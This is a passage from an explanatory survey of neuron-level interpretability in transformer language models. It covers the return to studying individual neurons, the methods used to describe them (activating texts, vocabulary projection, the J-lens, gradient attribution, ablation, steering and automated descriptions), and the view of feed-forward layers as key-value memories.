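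The belief that neurons were uninterpretable then influenced which methods researchers chose. Arora and colleagues write that most researchers who traced circuits worked either with coarse components, such as whole attention heads, or with learned dictionaries. When these researchers compared neurons with learned features, they used sublayer outputs instead of activations, which probably helped the belief last.

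Work on neurons never stopped, however. Tigges and colleagues cite neuron studies from 2021, 2022, 2024 and 2025, several of which build on the idea of feed-forward layers as memories. The speech study by Lin and colleagues also belongs to this period, although they found "little, if any" earlier neuron analysis of speech models. So neurons fell out of favor mainly with researchers who wanted to decompose whole networks, while those looking for the neurons behind one particular property kept studying them.

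### The return to neurons

The first large return to studying neurons came in October 2024, when Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, released automated descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They covered when a neuron is active but not what it adds to the residual stream. For example, Shone and Dunlap found that the description of the neuron that promotes "John" did not mention John.

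Transluce published its first circuit results for neurons in 2025 and the full paper by Arora and colleagues in January 2026. On a test of subject-verb agreement, circuits made of neurons were as small and as faithful to the model as circuits made of learned features. The researchers attribute this to two changes in method. They used activations instead of sublayer outputs, and they estimated each neuron's influence with a less noisy technique. They also note that a dictionary of learned features reproduces the model imperfectly, leaving an error that nobody can interpret, and that applying one throughout a model's training takes extra computation.

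Goodfire, an interpretability company, brought the argument to a wider audience. According to inneratom-ai, Cammarata's October essay went viral. Cammarata estimates in the essay that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 1.7 percent from 2023 because the model, the unit and the standard of interpretability differ. In the companion paper, which appeared on November 10, Tigges and colleagues used AI research agents to run experiments on neurons and write the descriptions, work that would have taken people far longer in 2020.

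On November 23, two researchers at Anthropic published a pair of posts. The first answers the three objections to neurons. The second, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tests neurons as tools for detecting harmful text and steering a model's behaviour. On November 28, inneratom-ai published the first direct reply to Goodfire, objecting that all of the sparsity figures in the companion paper came from a single model and reporting measurements on 23 open models.

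Most interpretability work still focuses on things other than neurons. In their November posts, Shone and Dunlap describe most interpretability tools as built on learned features, directions in the residual stream, or separate models that put activations into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a prominent tool of the last kind, which translates residual-stream vectors into text. Anthropic used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release.

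Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of decomposing whole models into interpretable components. The team now favours research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey attributes the change to the growing need for such research, so it is not evidence that the team now favours studying neurons.

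## How do researchers find out what a neuron does?

Researchers usually start with the texts that activate a neuron, to learn when it is active. They then examine its weights to learn what its output vector does to the rest of the model, and finally intervene in the running model to test whether the model's behaviour depends on the neuron. A full account of a neuron requires all three steps, but much of the early case against neurons relied only on the first.

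### Collecting the texts that activate a neuron

Researchers run the model over a large body of text, record the neuron's activation at every token, and read the passages with the highest values. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this for every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using a million chatbot conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text. For one neuron, the top passages mention Q-learning, upper confidence bounds and off-policy learning. Anyone who knows the field can guess that the neuron responds to reinforcement learning vocabulary.

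Researchers need two such lists for a gated neuron, one for its most negative activations and one for its most positive. In another of Choi and colleagues' examples, the passages in the negative list mention Puget Sound, the Pacific Northwest and Kent, Washington, while those in the positive list mention the eastern Sierra and the east coast. Either list alone would suggest that the neuron responds to one region, but together they suggest that it distinguishes west from east.

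The passages that activate a neuron most strongly can also misrepresent what it does the rest of the time. A neuron may be highly active on a handful of passages about one subject and moderately active on thousands about something else. Choi and colleagues noticed that some behaviours they wanted to explain depended on neurons whose activations were below the top range, where their descriptions of those neurons might not apply. Researchers can address this by sampling passages from the whole range of activations, but they then have to read many more passages, and the patterns are often harder to see.

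What a neuron seems to respond to also depends on which texts researchers use. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran BERT on sentences from four datasets, including Wikipedia, a collection of books, and questions from the website Quora. For each unit studied, people read the sentences with the highest values and looked for a common theme. They often found one, but they usually found a different theme for the same unit in another dataset. The same happened with random directions in BERT's vector space.

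Bolukbasi and colleagues give two reasons. Sentences with similar meanings lie close together in that space, so the far end of almost any direction holds sentences that resemble one another. And each dataset covers only a narrow slice of possible English, so the sentences at the far end change with the dataset. Their "neurons" were coordinates of BERT's hidden states, so the experiment doesn't show how often researchers misread feed-forward neurons in this way. But a narrow dataset can mislead a researcher about any kind of unit, so it makes sense to check a description on a second dataset and to compare the neuron with random directions.

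### Reading the output vector

The passages show when a neuron is active, but not what it then contributes. To find that out, a researcher can multiply the neuron's output vector w by U, the model's final matrix, which gives one score for each token in the vocabulary:

z = U w

Vocabulary projection multiplies a neuron's output weights by the model's unembedding matrix to give each token in the vocabulary a score. When the neuron's activation is positive, it promotes the tokens with the highest scores and suppresses those with the lowest. When the activation is negative, it does the reverse. This method doesn't require any text or running the model.

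The distribution of the token scores is also informative. Its kurtosis is high when a few tokens score far above or below the rest. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) measured this kurtosis for neurons that an earlier study had linked to single concepts. The median such neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90 percent of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95 percent in OLMo-7B.

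Vocabulary projection ignores everything that happens between the neuron and the end of the model. That does little harm in the last layers. Further back, later sublayers may read the neuron's contribution and add something quite different in response. The J-lens, which the second section introduced as a way to turn hidden states into words, corrects for this. (The forum writer mischief (2026), in *the logit lens zoo*, loosely defines a lens as anything that turns a model's activations into output that people can more or less read.)

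To build the J-lens for a given layer, researchers ask how a small change in each coordinate of the hidden state there would move each coordinate of the final hidden state, at the same token or a later one. The answers form a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* averages this matrix over many token positions in 1,000 prompts:

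J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer

That paper applies the result to hidden states. A neuron's contribution is simply an addition to the hidden state, so the same matrix can also translate an output vector, and Shone and Dunlap use it this way:

z = U J w

Suppose a residual stream has two coordinates, and the final matrix reads the score for "red" from the first and the score for "blue" from the second. A neuron with the output vector (−1, 0.5) then appears to suppress "red" and promote "blue". But suppose later layers, on average, turn a small addition (p, q) into (2q, p). The neuron's contribution then reaches the final matrix as (1, −1), so it promotes "red" and suppresses "blue".

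Averaging separates what a vector generally makes the model more likely to produce from the vector's effect in one prompt, but it can make the lens miss effects that occur only in particular contexts. The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, an outside assessment that Anthropic commissioned, predicts that the lens will be useful but limited in practice, mainly for generating hypotheses about unusual behaviour.

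Erratic derivatives at a minority of token positions cause some of the noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a revised version called the J++ lens. It groups similar hidden states, fits a separate Jacobian to each group, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights that mostly discard the bad groups. In their tests, it picked up the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens.

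Neither vocabulary projection nor the J-lens can describe a neuron whose contribution never turns into words. For example, a neuron might add a signal that influences which positions a later attention head attends to. Its token list would look meaningless, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the neuron does nothing.

### The neuron that adds "John"

Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the "John" neuron from the first section, shows why both kinds of evidence are necessary. Choi and colleagues' description of when it is active doesn't mention "John". The two prompts are about unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program and the fourth Gospel, so someone who looked only at the subjects might call the neuron polysemantic.

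The output vector resolves the puzzle, but only if the researcher gets the sign right. Because this neuron works through its negative pole, the relevant tokens are those at the bottom of the list for w. With made-up numbers, if w lowers the score for "John" by 0.5 per unit of activation, an activation of −2 raises it:

(−2) × (−0.5) = +1

The neuron makes this same contribution in both prompts, but a researcher who read only the top of the token list would miss it.

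This evidence does not show how much either answer depends on the neuron. Other neurons and attention heads may also promote "John", and the model might give the right answer without this neuron. To find out, researchers have to measure the neuron's effect on a particular output.

### Estimating influence with gradients

Attribution methods start from a number m that summarises the behaviour of interest. To study subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues use the difference between two logits, such as those for "are" and "is" after "The parents". The simplest attribution score multiplies a neuron's activation by the gradient, the rate at which m changes as the activation changes:

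score = a × ∂m/∂a

The model has to run forwards once to produce m and backwards once to produce the gradient for every neuron at every token. By contrast, ablating the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B one at a time would take 458,752 further runs for every prompt, one for each neuron.

A gradient describes only small changes, and this can make an important neuron look irrelevant. Suppose that m rises with a neuron's activation until the activation reaches 3, and then stays at 3:

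m = 3 − ReLU(3 − a)

If the activation is 4, a slight increase or decrease doesn't change m, so the gradient and the score are both zero. But setting the activation to zero would lower m from 3 to 0.

Integrated gradients, which the previous section described for tokens, deals with this by averaging the gradient over the whole path from a baseline activation a′ to the actual one:

score = (a − a′) × average of ∂m/∂a between a′ and a

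With a baseline of zero, the gradient in the example is 1 for the first three quarters of the path and 0 for the rest, so the exact score is 4 × 0.75 = 3, which matches the effect of ablation. In practice, researchers evaluate the gradient at a limited number of points. Arora and colleagues use ten, which requires ten backward passes and would give 2.8 here. In deep models, the gradients along the path are also noisy.

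RelP, the method that Arora and colleagues prefer, needs only one backward pass. It replaces each nonlinear operation with a linear one that gives the same result on the prompt in question, and takes the gradient of this replacement model:

score = (a − a′) × ∂m_linear/∂a

SiLU(z) equals z multiplied by a factor that depends on z. RelP computes this factor once and then treats it as a constant. It does the same with attention weights and with the number the model divides the hidden state by before each sublayer. Where a gated neuron multiplies its gate result by its up result, RelP halves the gradient so that the product's contribution is split between the two results instead of counted in full for each.

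For example, a gated neuron with g · x = 2 and u · x = 1.5 has an activation of 2.64. Multiplying each dot product by its ordinary gradient assigns 3.27 to the gate vector and 2.64 to the up vector, for a total of 5.91, more than twice the actual activation. RelP, with its halving, assigns 1.32 to each, for the correct total of 2.64.

RelP is still a description of the model near one input, so it doesn't solve the problem of the flat region. Applied to the earlier example, with the analogous rule for ReLU, it gives zero:

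| Method | Cost | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 1 backward pass | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, ten points | 10 backward passes | 2.8 |
| RelP | 1 backward pass | 0 |
| Setting the activation to zero | 1 extra forward run per neuron | 3 |

Real models are built differently from this example. Arora and colleagues found that RelP identified smaller sets of important neurons than integrated gradients did in most of their comparisons.

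All three attribution scores can also depend on the baseline. Arora and colleagues often take a′ from a second prompt that differs in one respect, such as "The parent" instead of "The parents". A neuron that is equally active in both prompts then scores zero, even if the model couldn't produce a verb without it. The same neuron could score highly with a baseline of zero. Using a second prompt is therefore appropriate for studying singular and plural, but misleading for studying how the model produces verbs at all.

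### Ablation and steering

Because attribution is an estimate, researchers check the highest-scoring neurons by changing their activations and running the model again. If ablating a neuron changes the output, the neuron was contributing on that prompt. If the output stays the same, the neuron may still matter, because another neuron may have the same effect. Suppose the earlier formula had two neurons as inputs, m = 3 − ReLU(3 − a₁ − a₂), each with an activation of 4. Ablating either one leaves m at 3, so researchers who ablated only one at a time would conclude that neither contributes, but ablating both lowers m to 0.

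Steering does the opposite of ablation. The researcher raises the activation, or adds a multiple of the output vector directly to the residual stream, and observes how the model's behaviour changes. The *Neuron Persona Library* reports the results of doing this to every one of the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B, with the question "Who are you?" each time. The added vector was

± α × r × w / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of the output vector, r is the typical length of the hidden state at that layer, and α started at 1.25 and went down to 0.5 if the reply was incoherent. Each neuron had two trials, one in each direction. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9 percent, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Pushing up neuron 271 in layer 7 produced the reply "I am a smallpox virus."

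Results like this give quick hints about an output vector, but they show little about what the neuron normally does. A push about as long as the whole hidden state is far larger than what one neuron normally adds, and it takes effect whether or not the neuron would have been active. The replies are also somewhat unstable. Under strong pushes, about a third changed when the researchers only processed them in different batches, although 536 of 580 clear personas survived three such changes. Claude Haiku 5.5 sorted the replies into categories, and no person has checked them. To show that a persona is specific to one neuron, researchers would also have to push the model equally hard in random directions.

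### Searching for neurons that track a property

The methods described so far are for finding out what a given neuron does. A researcher can also start with a property, such as whether a text is in French, and look for neurons that predict it. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues did this in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023). They selected the k neurons most useful for predicting the property, trained a probe on those neurons alone, and measured its accuracy.

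Varying k shows how widely the information is spread. If a single neuron predicts the property almost as well as the whole layer, it is a good candidate for closer study. If accuracy rises slowly as k grows, the information is distributed over many neurons. Many neurons may also carry the same information. In the hallucination studies of the second section, for example, several hundred random neurons did nearly as well as carefully selected ones.

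A successful sparse probe does not show that the neuron responds only to the labelled property, or that the model uses it. For example, a neuron that separates French from English might also be active on Spanish, and the researcher won't notice unless the labelled texts include Spanish. The method also cannot discover a property that nobody thought to label.

Searching a large number of neurons also produces false discoveries. Suppose a researcher has 100 texts, half with a property and half without, and no neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is related to that property. Each neuron classifies the texts no better than a coin flip, but about 18 of the model's 458,752 neurons will still get at least 70 of the 100 right by luck. Testing the selected neurons on new texts exposes most of these false discoveries.

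In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found apparently significant activity, because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of locations it tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. Attribution, probing, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can all yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each finding against explicit alternative explanations. A simple first step is to repeat the analysis on a randomly initialised copy of the model.

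### Letting models write the descriptions

A person can examine a few hundred neurons by hand, but not several hundred thousand. OpenAI's *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, automated the work with a method that later research followed. GPT-4 received passages that strongly activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL, with the activation at each token, and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations on other passages from the explanation alone. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means the predictions don't track the real activations.

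Most explanations scored poorly, with an average of 0.151. About 5,200 of the 307,200 neurons (1.7 percent) counted as interpretable, meaning that their explanations accounted for roughly half or more of the variation in their activations. This measure was generous because the test included many of the passages that activated each neuron most strongly. Far fewer neurons qualified when the explanations were scored on random text alone.

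Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested the highest-scoring of these explanations in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They first checked whether each neuron was active on text that fitted its explanation and inactive on other text. Then they copied the neuron's activation from one prompt into another to see whether the model's output changed as the explanation predicted. Even these explanations made many errors in the first test, and the neurons had little or no causal effect in the second.

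The first result undermines the explanations more than the second does. If a neuron responds to a few phrases about a subject, an explanation that names the subject can score well on the passages that activate the neuron most, even though the neuron is inactive on most other mentions of the subject. The second result is harder to interpret. An explanation of when a neuron is active could be accurate even if many other neurons have the same function, so that changing this one alone would have little effect.

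A year later, Transluce released the descriptions by Choi and colleagues, who used an improved version of this procedure and described each pole separately. The main change was to generate 25 candidate descriptions and keep the one with the highest score. Candidates for the same neuron could score very differently. For one neuron in the last layer, an early set of five included "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", which scored 0.01, and a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", which scored 0.86.

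To make scoring affordable at this scale, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict activations from descriptions. The project cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. One of the researchers also described 100 neurons by hand, taking 3.6 minutes for each. At that rate, describing just one pole of every neuron would have taken about 27,500 hours.

The automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the human ones 0.55, but the model that assigned these scores had been trained on similar automated descriptions, so it may have favoured them. When a larger model without this training did the scoring, both averages fell, though the automated descriptions still scored slightly higher, at 0.38 against 0.34. The drop shows that scores depend on the scoring model as well as the neuron, so scores from different projects, including the 0.151 from 2023, are not directly comparable.

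The weakness that Huang and colleagues had exposed also remained. Of the 25 passages in each test, 20 were among those that activated the neuron most strongly and only five were random, so a description could score well without covering the neuron's moderate activations. Choi and colleagues themselves found "bible" neurons that were active on passages with no biblical content.

Descriptions based on weights avoid some of this bias. Avrahamy and colleagues take a neuron's gate and up vectors and search for nearby directions that line up with small groups of related tokens. They then combine the descriptions of these directions into one for each pole. A judge model was given passages that activated the neuron and chose which of two descriptions explained the activation better. On passages ranked 100th to 500th in activation strength, it chose the weight-based descriptions over those of Choi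 and colleagues in 63 to 69 percent of comparisons, depending on the layer. The test covered only 150 neurons in three layers, all in the middle or later part of the model. These descriptions, too, come from the input side, so they can't show what a neuron contributes once it is active.

Tigges and colleagues used AI research agents to produce the newest descriptions. They test these descriptions partly by having a model write new text that should activate the neuron. This test is demanding because a description that merely fits the recorded passages will often fail it. They report 95 percent accuracy at predicting whether a neuron will be active in a passage, compared with random text.

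Much of this material is now public, so researchers can look up a neuron before running any experiments. OpenAI and Transluce have released their neuron descriptions, and Goodfire has an atlas of the neurons that Tigges and colleagues studied. Neuronpedia, the largest general platform of this kind, hosts more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and related data. It covers learned features and J-lens readings as well as neurons.

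No single type of evidence is enough to choose a neuron for practical use. When Shone and Dunlap looked for neurons that could detect harmful text or steer a model, they combined the passages that activated each neuron most strongly, the automated descriptions and the J-lens readings of the output vectors. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search then picked the neurons whose inputs and outputs both suited the purpose.

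## What does it mean to call the feed-forward layer a memory?

The word "memory" covers three claims about the feed-forward layer. The mathematical claim is that the layer's formula has the form of a lookup in a table of keys and values. A stronger claim is that each neuron links a pattern in the text to the tokens likely to come next. The most ambitious is that neurons store facts, such as which city is the capital of France. The mathematical claim holds for any feed-forward layer, even one with random weights, so it isn't evidence of what a trained model has learned. The claim about patterns and tokens has partial support, mainly in upper layers, but the experiments behind it don't test whether neurons store facts.

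### The resemblance to attention

A key-value memory compares a query with every stored key and returns a weighted sum of the stored values, with the most weight on the values whose keys match best. In the feed-forward layer, the hidden state x is the query, the input vectors are the keys, the activations are the match strengths and the output vectors are the values. An attention head does something similar with a query q. Without its scaling factor and final matrix, the two formulas are:

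Attention: s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + …, where sᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ) / (exp(q · k₁) + exp(q · k₂) + …)

Feed-forward: a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …, where aᵢ = ReLU(kᵢ · x)

The comparison is usually credited to *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory* (Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues, 2019), but it is slightly older. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) points out that Vaswani and colleagues had described it in an appendix to an early version of *Attention Is All You Need*.

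One difference is that attention normalises its weights and the feed-forward layer does not. The three neurons from the first section show the effect:

| Neuron | k · x | Weight with ReLU | Weight with softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.118 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | 0.006 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.876 |

Softmax weights always add up to 1, so a better match for one key lowers the weights of the others. If neuron 3's match rose from 3 to 4, neuron 1's softmax weight would fall from 0.118 to 0.047, but its ReLU activation would stay at 1. Many feed-forward keys can therefore contribute strongly at once, as *One Wide Feedforward is All You Need* (2023) notes. They can also all contribute nothing, whereas softmax weights still add up to 1 when every key matches badly. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in AI models, reports a hypothesis that this less precise retrieval makes unrelated facts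 more likely to share keys.

The other difference is where the keys and values come from. An attention head computes them from the tokens of the current text, so they change with every text. A feed-forward layer's keys and values are weights, which stay the same once training ends.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues combined the two kinds. They removed the feed-forward sublayers, gave each attention head an extra set of fixed keys and values, and applied a single softmax across these and the ones from the text. On a standard test of predicting Wikipedia text character by character, their model with 114 million parameters matched a Transformer with 209 million. Without the fixed vectors, performance was poor. A version that kept the sublayers separate and only replaced ReLU with softmax did worse than the merged model, so the switch to softmax alone did not explain the result.

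Gated neurons fit the key-value picture less well, because each has two keys, the gate and up vectors, and can subtract its value as well as add it. Gerstner and Schütze found what they call double checking in many neurons, where the two vectors are almost perpendicular but still seem to represent the same concept.

Irie and colleagues show how little the formal resemblance establishes. Each step of gradient descent adds to a layer's weight matrix a product of a training input xₜ and an error signal eₜ. The output of any linear layer trained this way is therefore

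W x = W₀ x + (x₁ · x) e₁ + (x₂ · x) e₂ + …

where W₀ holds the initial weights. In this form, the layer is a key-value memory of everything it saw in training, and it never forgets anything. Yet when Irie and colleagues trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits and then on pictures of clothing, its accuracy on digits fell from 97 to 45 percent. It classified one clear "1" as a "3" because pictures of dresses, which shared the label 3, also matched strongly. The digits were formally still in the memory, but the classifier no longer retrieved the right ones.

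### What the keys respond to

In 2020, Geva and colleagues examined what the keys and values in a trained model contained. The model had 16 layers and 247 million parameters, and was trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They sampled ten neurons per layer, 160 in all, and computed each neuron's activation on every prefix of every sentence in the training set. The prefixes of "I love dogs", for example, are "I", "I love" and "I love dogs".

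For each neuron, graduate students in language processing then read the 25 beginnings that activated it most. They looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25 and labelled each one as shallow (such as a shared last word) or semantic (such as a shared topic). They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Together, the patterns covered 65 to 80 percent of the beginnings, depending on the layer.

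Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, and semantic ones were more common in layers 10 to 16. One neuron in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes", while one in layer 16 responded to passages about television shows. A separate test on 1,600 neurons supported this division. Removing the last word of an input changed the activation more than removing the first, but removing the last word had less effect in the upper layers, which is consistent with those neurons depending less on exact wording.

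These results describe only the 25 strongest of more than 100 million activations per neuron, which may not be typical of the rest. Three similar passages out of 25 were enough to count as a pattern, which is a low threshold, and only one person labelled each neuron. The study also did not compare neurons with random directions, in which Bolukbasi and colleagues later found apparent themes too. Keys had an average of 3.6 patterns each, so a typical key did not stand for one thing, although some of the patterns overlapped. One neuron, for instance, had both "ends with the word 'press'" and "press/news related".

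### Whether the values predict the next token

To interpret the values, Geva and colleagues used vocabulary projection, described in the previous section. For each neuron, they took the token that its output vector promoted most and checked whether that token came next in the passage that activated the neuron most strongly. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. The match rate rose from layer 11 onward, reaching 3.5 percent, or about 143 of a layer's 4,096 neurons. A token picked at random from the vocabulary would match 0.0004 percent of the time.

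That comparison makes 3.5 percent look more impressive than it is, because some words are far more common than others. Always guessing "the" would be right about one time in twenty in ordinary English. A better control would pair each key with the value of another neuron in the same layer and measure how far agreement fell. Some individual links are still striking. One neuron in layer 15 promotes "part", and of the 50 passages that activate it most strongly, 92 percent continue with that word, as in "owing in large part". Geva and colleagues also examined the 100 values with the most confident predictions, 97 of which were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, at least one of the neuron's top 50 passages continued with the predicted word.

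The near-zero agreement in lower layers may mean that the values there don't encode next tokens, or that they encode them in a form that later layers still have to convert. Vocabulary projection can't distinguish the two because it skips the later layers.

Even where a value does predict a word, the layer as a whole usually predicts something else. On 4,000 new passages, the layer's top token differed from the top token of every single neuron in at least about 68 percent of cases, whichever layer they looked at. This can happen when several neurons agree on a second choice:

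| | "cat" | "dog" | "cow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A adds | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Neuron B adds | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Together | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Two neurons can together favour "dog" even when neither does alone. When at least one neuron predicted the same word as the layer, that word was a common one such as "the" or "of" in 60 percent of cases, and the input text had fewer than five tokens in 43 percent. Geva and colleagues suggest that the model may store very common patterns in individual neurons and combine many neurons for everything else.

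Similar blending happens between layers. Adding the feed-forward layer's output to the hidden state usually left the top predicted word unchanged. When the top word did change, the new one was rarely the layer's own top word and more often a compromise that neither the layer nor the hidden state had ranked first. So even if each neuron is a memory, a prediction seldom comes from a single neuron.

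These findings come from one small model with ReLU neurons. Geva and colleagues expected them to extend to other Transformers but left the tests to later work. They did not change any neurons, so the agreement between keys and values is a correlation.

### From next tokens to concepts

In the 2022 follow-up, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues no longer required a value to predict one exact word, and instead asked whether the tokens it promotes have something in common. A token's projection score is fixed after training, and the neuron's activation multiplies it. If the score is 0.5, an activation of 2 raises the token's logit by 1, which multiplies the token's probability relative to that of an unaffected token by about 2.7.

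Graduate students looked for concepts among the 30 highest-scoring tokens of each value. They examined 160 values from the earlier 16-layer model and 120 from the small version of GPT-2, and compared them with random vectors that had the same average and spread. A concept had to cover at least four tokens:

| Share of top tokens that fit a concept | 16-layer model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual values | 55.1% | 37% |
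| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Whole layer outputs, without common words and punctuation | 19.7% | 11.8% |

One value in GPT-2 promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", along with "burgers" and "sushi". Concepts appeared in every layer, including those where the 2020 study had found almost no agreement with next words. The random vectors are an important control because people evidently find some patterns in meaningless lists. The last row supports studying neurons individually, since a layer's summed output was no easier to interpret than a random vector. But most of the top tokens in GPT-2 fitted no concept. Geva and colleagues think the students missed some concepts because they had to judge rare words and word fragments without context.

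The 2022 results suggest that feed-forward layers change the leading prediction by promoting other words rather than by vetoing the leader, a possibility raised in the 2020 study. In a 24-layer GPT-2, the researchers looked at the ten strongest neurons in a layer whenever a word took the lead for good or lost it. When a word took the lead, these neurons raised its logit by 1.3 each on average, and the most favourable one raised it by 8.5. When a word lost the lead, the average change in its logit was only 0.1, so it fell behind mainly because other words rose. In the last two layers, however, some neurons pushed strongly against the leading word.

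The study also tested whether such neurons could control the model's output. The researchers picked ten values in GPT-2 that promoted words such as "safe" and "thank", and fixed their activations at 3. On 1,225 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5 to 30.8 percent. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 21.7 to 25.3. Ten values chosen by automated toxicity scores lowered the share only to 52.7 percent. The hand-picked values influenced the output, but holding neurons at a high activation doesn't show what they do in normal use.

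### Reading neurons from weights alone

Vocabulary projection gives a muddled list when a neuron promotes several kinds of token. Avrahamy and colleagues tried to separate the mixture in 2026, building on their finding that neurons linked to one concept tend to have projections with high kurtosis. Their method, ROTATE, starts from one of a neuron's weight vectors, w, and searches for another vector v of the same length that minimises

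loss = −λ log(1 + kurtosis(U v)) + 1 − cos(v, w)

U is the model's final matrix, as before, and the kurtosis scale is shifted so that a bell curve scores 0. The first term rewards a vector that singles out a few tokens, the rest of the formula keeps v close to w, and λ sets the balance between the two. The method then hides the tokens that stood out and searches again, so it has to find a different group. After 50 rounds it has a set of vectors, called vocabulary channels, each associated with its own group of tokens.

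The researchers tested the channels on 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B. A language model described each channel of the gate vector, then wrote some texts that fitted the description and some that didn't. A channel passed if the neuron was significantly more active on the fitting texts. In Llama, 71 and 58 percent of channels passed in the two layers, compared with 49 and 46 percent for the best alternative, which used sparse autoencoder features. In Gemma, the figures were 46 and 47 percent, compared with 34 and 37 percent. The comparison was uneven because the autoencoders were trained to describe the residual stream rather than to decompose neurons.

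In another test, a judge model received a passage that activated a neuron and chose the matching channel description from five options. It was right 49 to 60 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The channels therefore capture much of what activates these neurons but leave a large part unexplained. Finding the channels requires no text, but describing them did, because the language model describing them received activating passages as well as token lists.

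Avrahamy and colleagues removed single channels from output vectors and had the model put what remained into words. The removed channel's tokens appeared 87 to 90 percent less often, while removing a different channel made them slightly more frequent. This shows that the channels are separable parts of the vector, but the test doesn't measure how much each one affects the model's ordinary predictions.

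A researcher can also compare a neuron's key with its value without using the vocabulary. Gerstner and Schütze did this for 12 gated models, using the cosine between the up vector and the output vector. In all 12, the median cosine was positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the last ones. Neurons with a strongly positive cosine add more of what they detect, and those with a strongly negative cosine remove it. Such neurons adjust a signal that is already present rather than looking up new information. A moderately positive cosine is harder to interpret, because it could also come from a link between related concepts, such as Ireland and Dublin.

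In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, Ahn and Yu (2026) tested whether training ties each key to its own value. They shuffled the output vectors among a layer's neurons 999 times and measured how the pairing affected the layer's response to small changes in its input. The result for the original pairing fell outside the range of the shuffled versions in every trained model, but inside it in untrained models. When they shuffled the output vectors partway through training and then resumed, the output vectors changed to fit the input vectors they were now paired with, while the input vectors stayed as they were. This is better evidence for the pairing than the 3.5 percent agreement from 2020, because it includes an intervention and compares the real pairs with mismatched ones.

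The key-value pairs in a feed-forward layer mostly do not work like a lookup of the next word. In the largest models studied, which had 405 million parameters and ungated neurons, 83.2 percent of output vectors pointed against the direction that activated their neuron, up from half before training. Most neurons acted mainly through neurons in later layers. The few that noticeably changed the next-token scores were mostly in the last layers, so vocabulary projection accurately describes only a minority of neurons.

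The two studies seem to disagree about OLMo-1B, a gated model that appears in both. Oh and colleagues found that its most strongly coupled neurons opposed their inputs until the last layer and reinforced them there, nearly the reverse of Gerstner and Schütze's pattern. The results probably differ because Oh and colleagues averaged each neuron's sensitivity over many tokens, while Gerstner and Schütze's cosine describes the neuron with its gate open. On most tokens the gate may be closed, which makes SiLU slightly negative and reverses the sign of the sensitivity.

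### Associations and facts

These studies support a limited version of the memory claim. Training pairs keys with values, many keys respond to recognisable patterns, and many values promote related tokens. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats the pairs as ready-made alternatives to the features that sparse autoencoders learn.

Storing a fact requires more than promoting the right word after a particular phrase. If a group of neurons stores the fact that Paris is the capital of France, it should contribute to the answer however someone words the question, and changing it should alter that answer without affecting answers about other capitals. A neuron that promotes "Paris" after the words "capital of France" might fail both tests. It might respond only to that wording, or promote "Paris" in any text about France.

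The hidden state also complicates the comparison with memory. Attention has already mixed in information from other tokens before it reaches a feed-forward layer, so the query is rarely a single word that one could look up. *MemoryLLM* (2026) avoids this by training the feed-forward layers directly on token embeddings, which contain no context. Each layer then has one fixed output per vocabulary token and is literally a lookup table, but only because the model was designed this way.

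## What kinds of neuron have been found?

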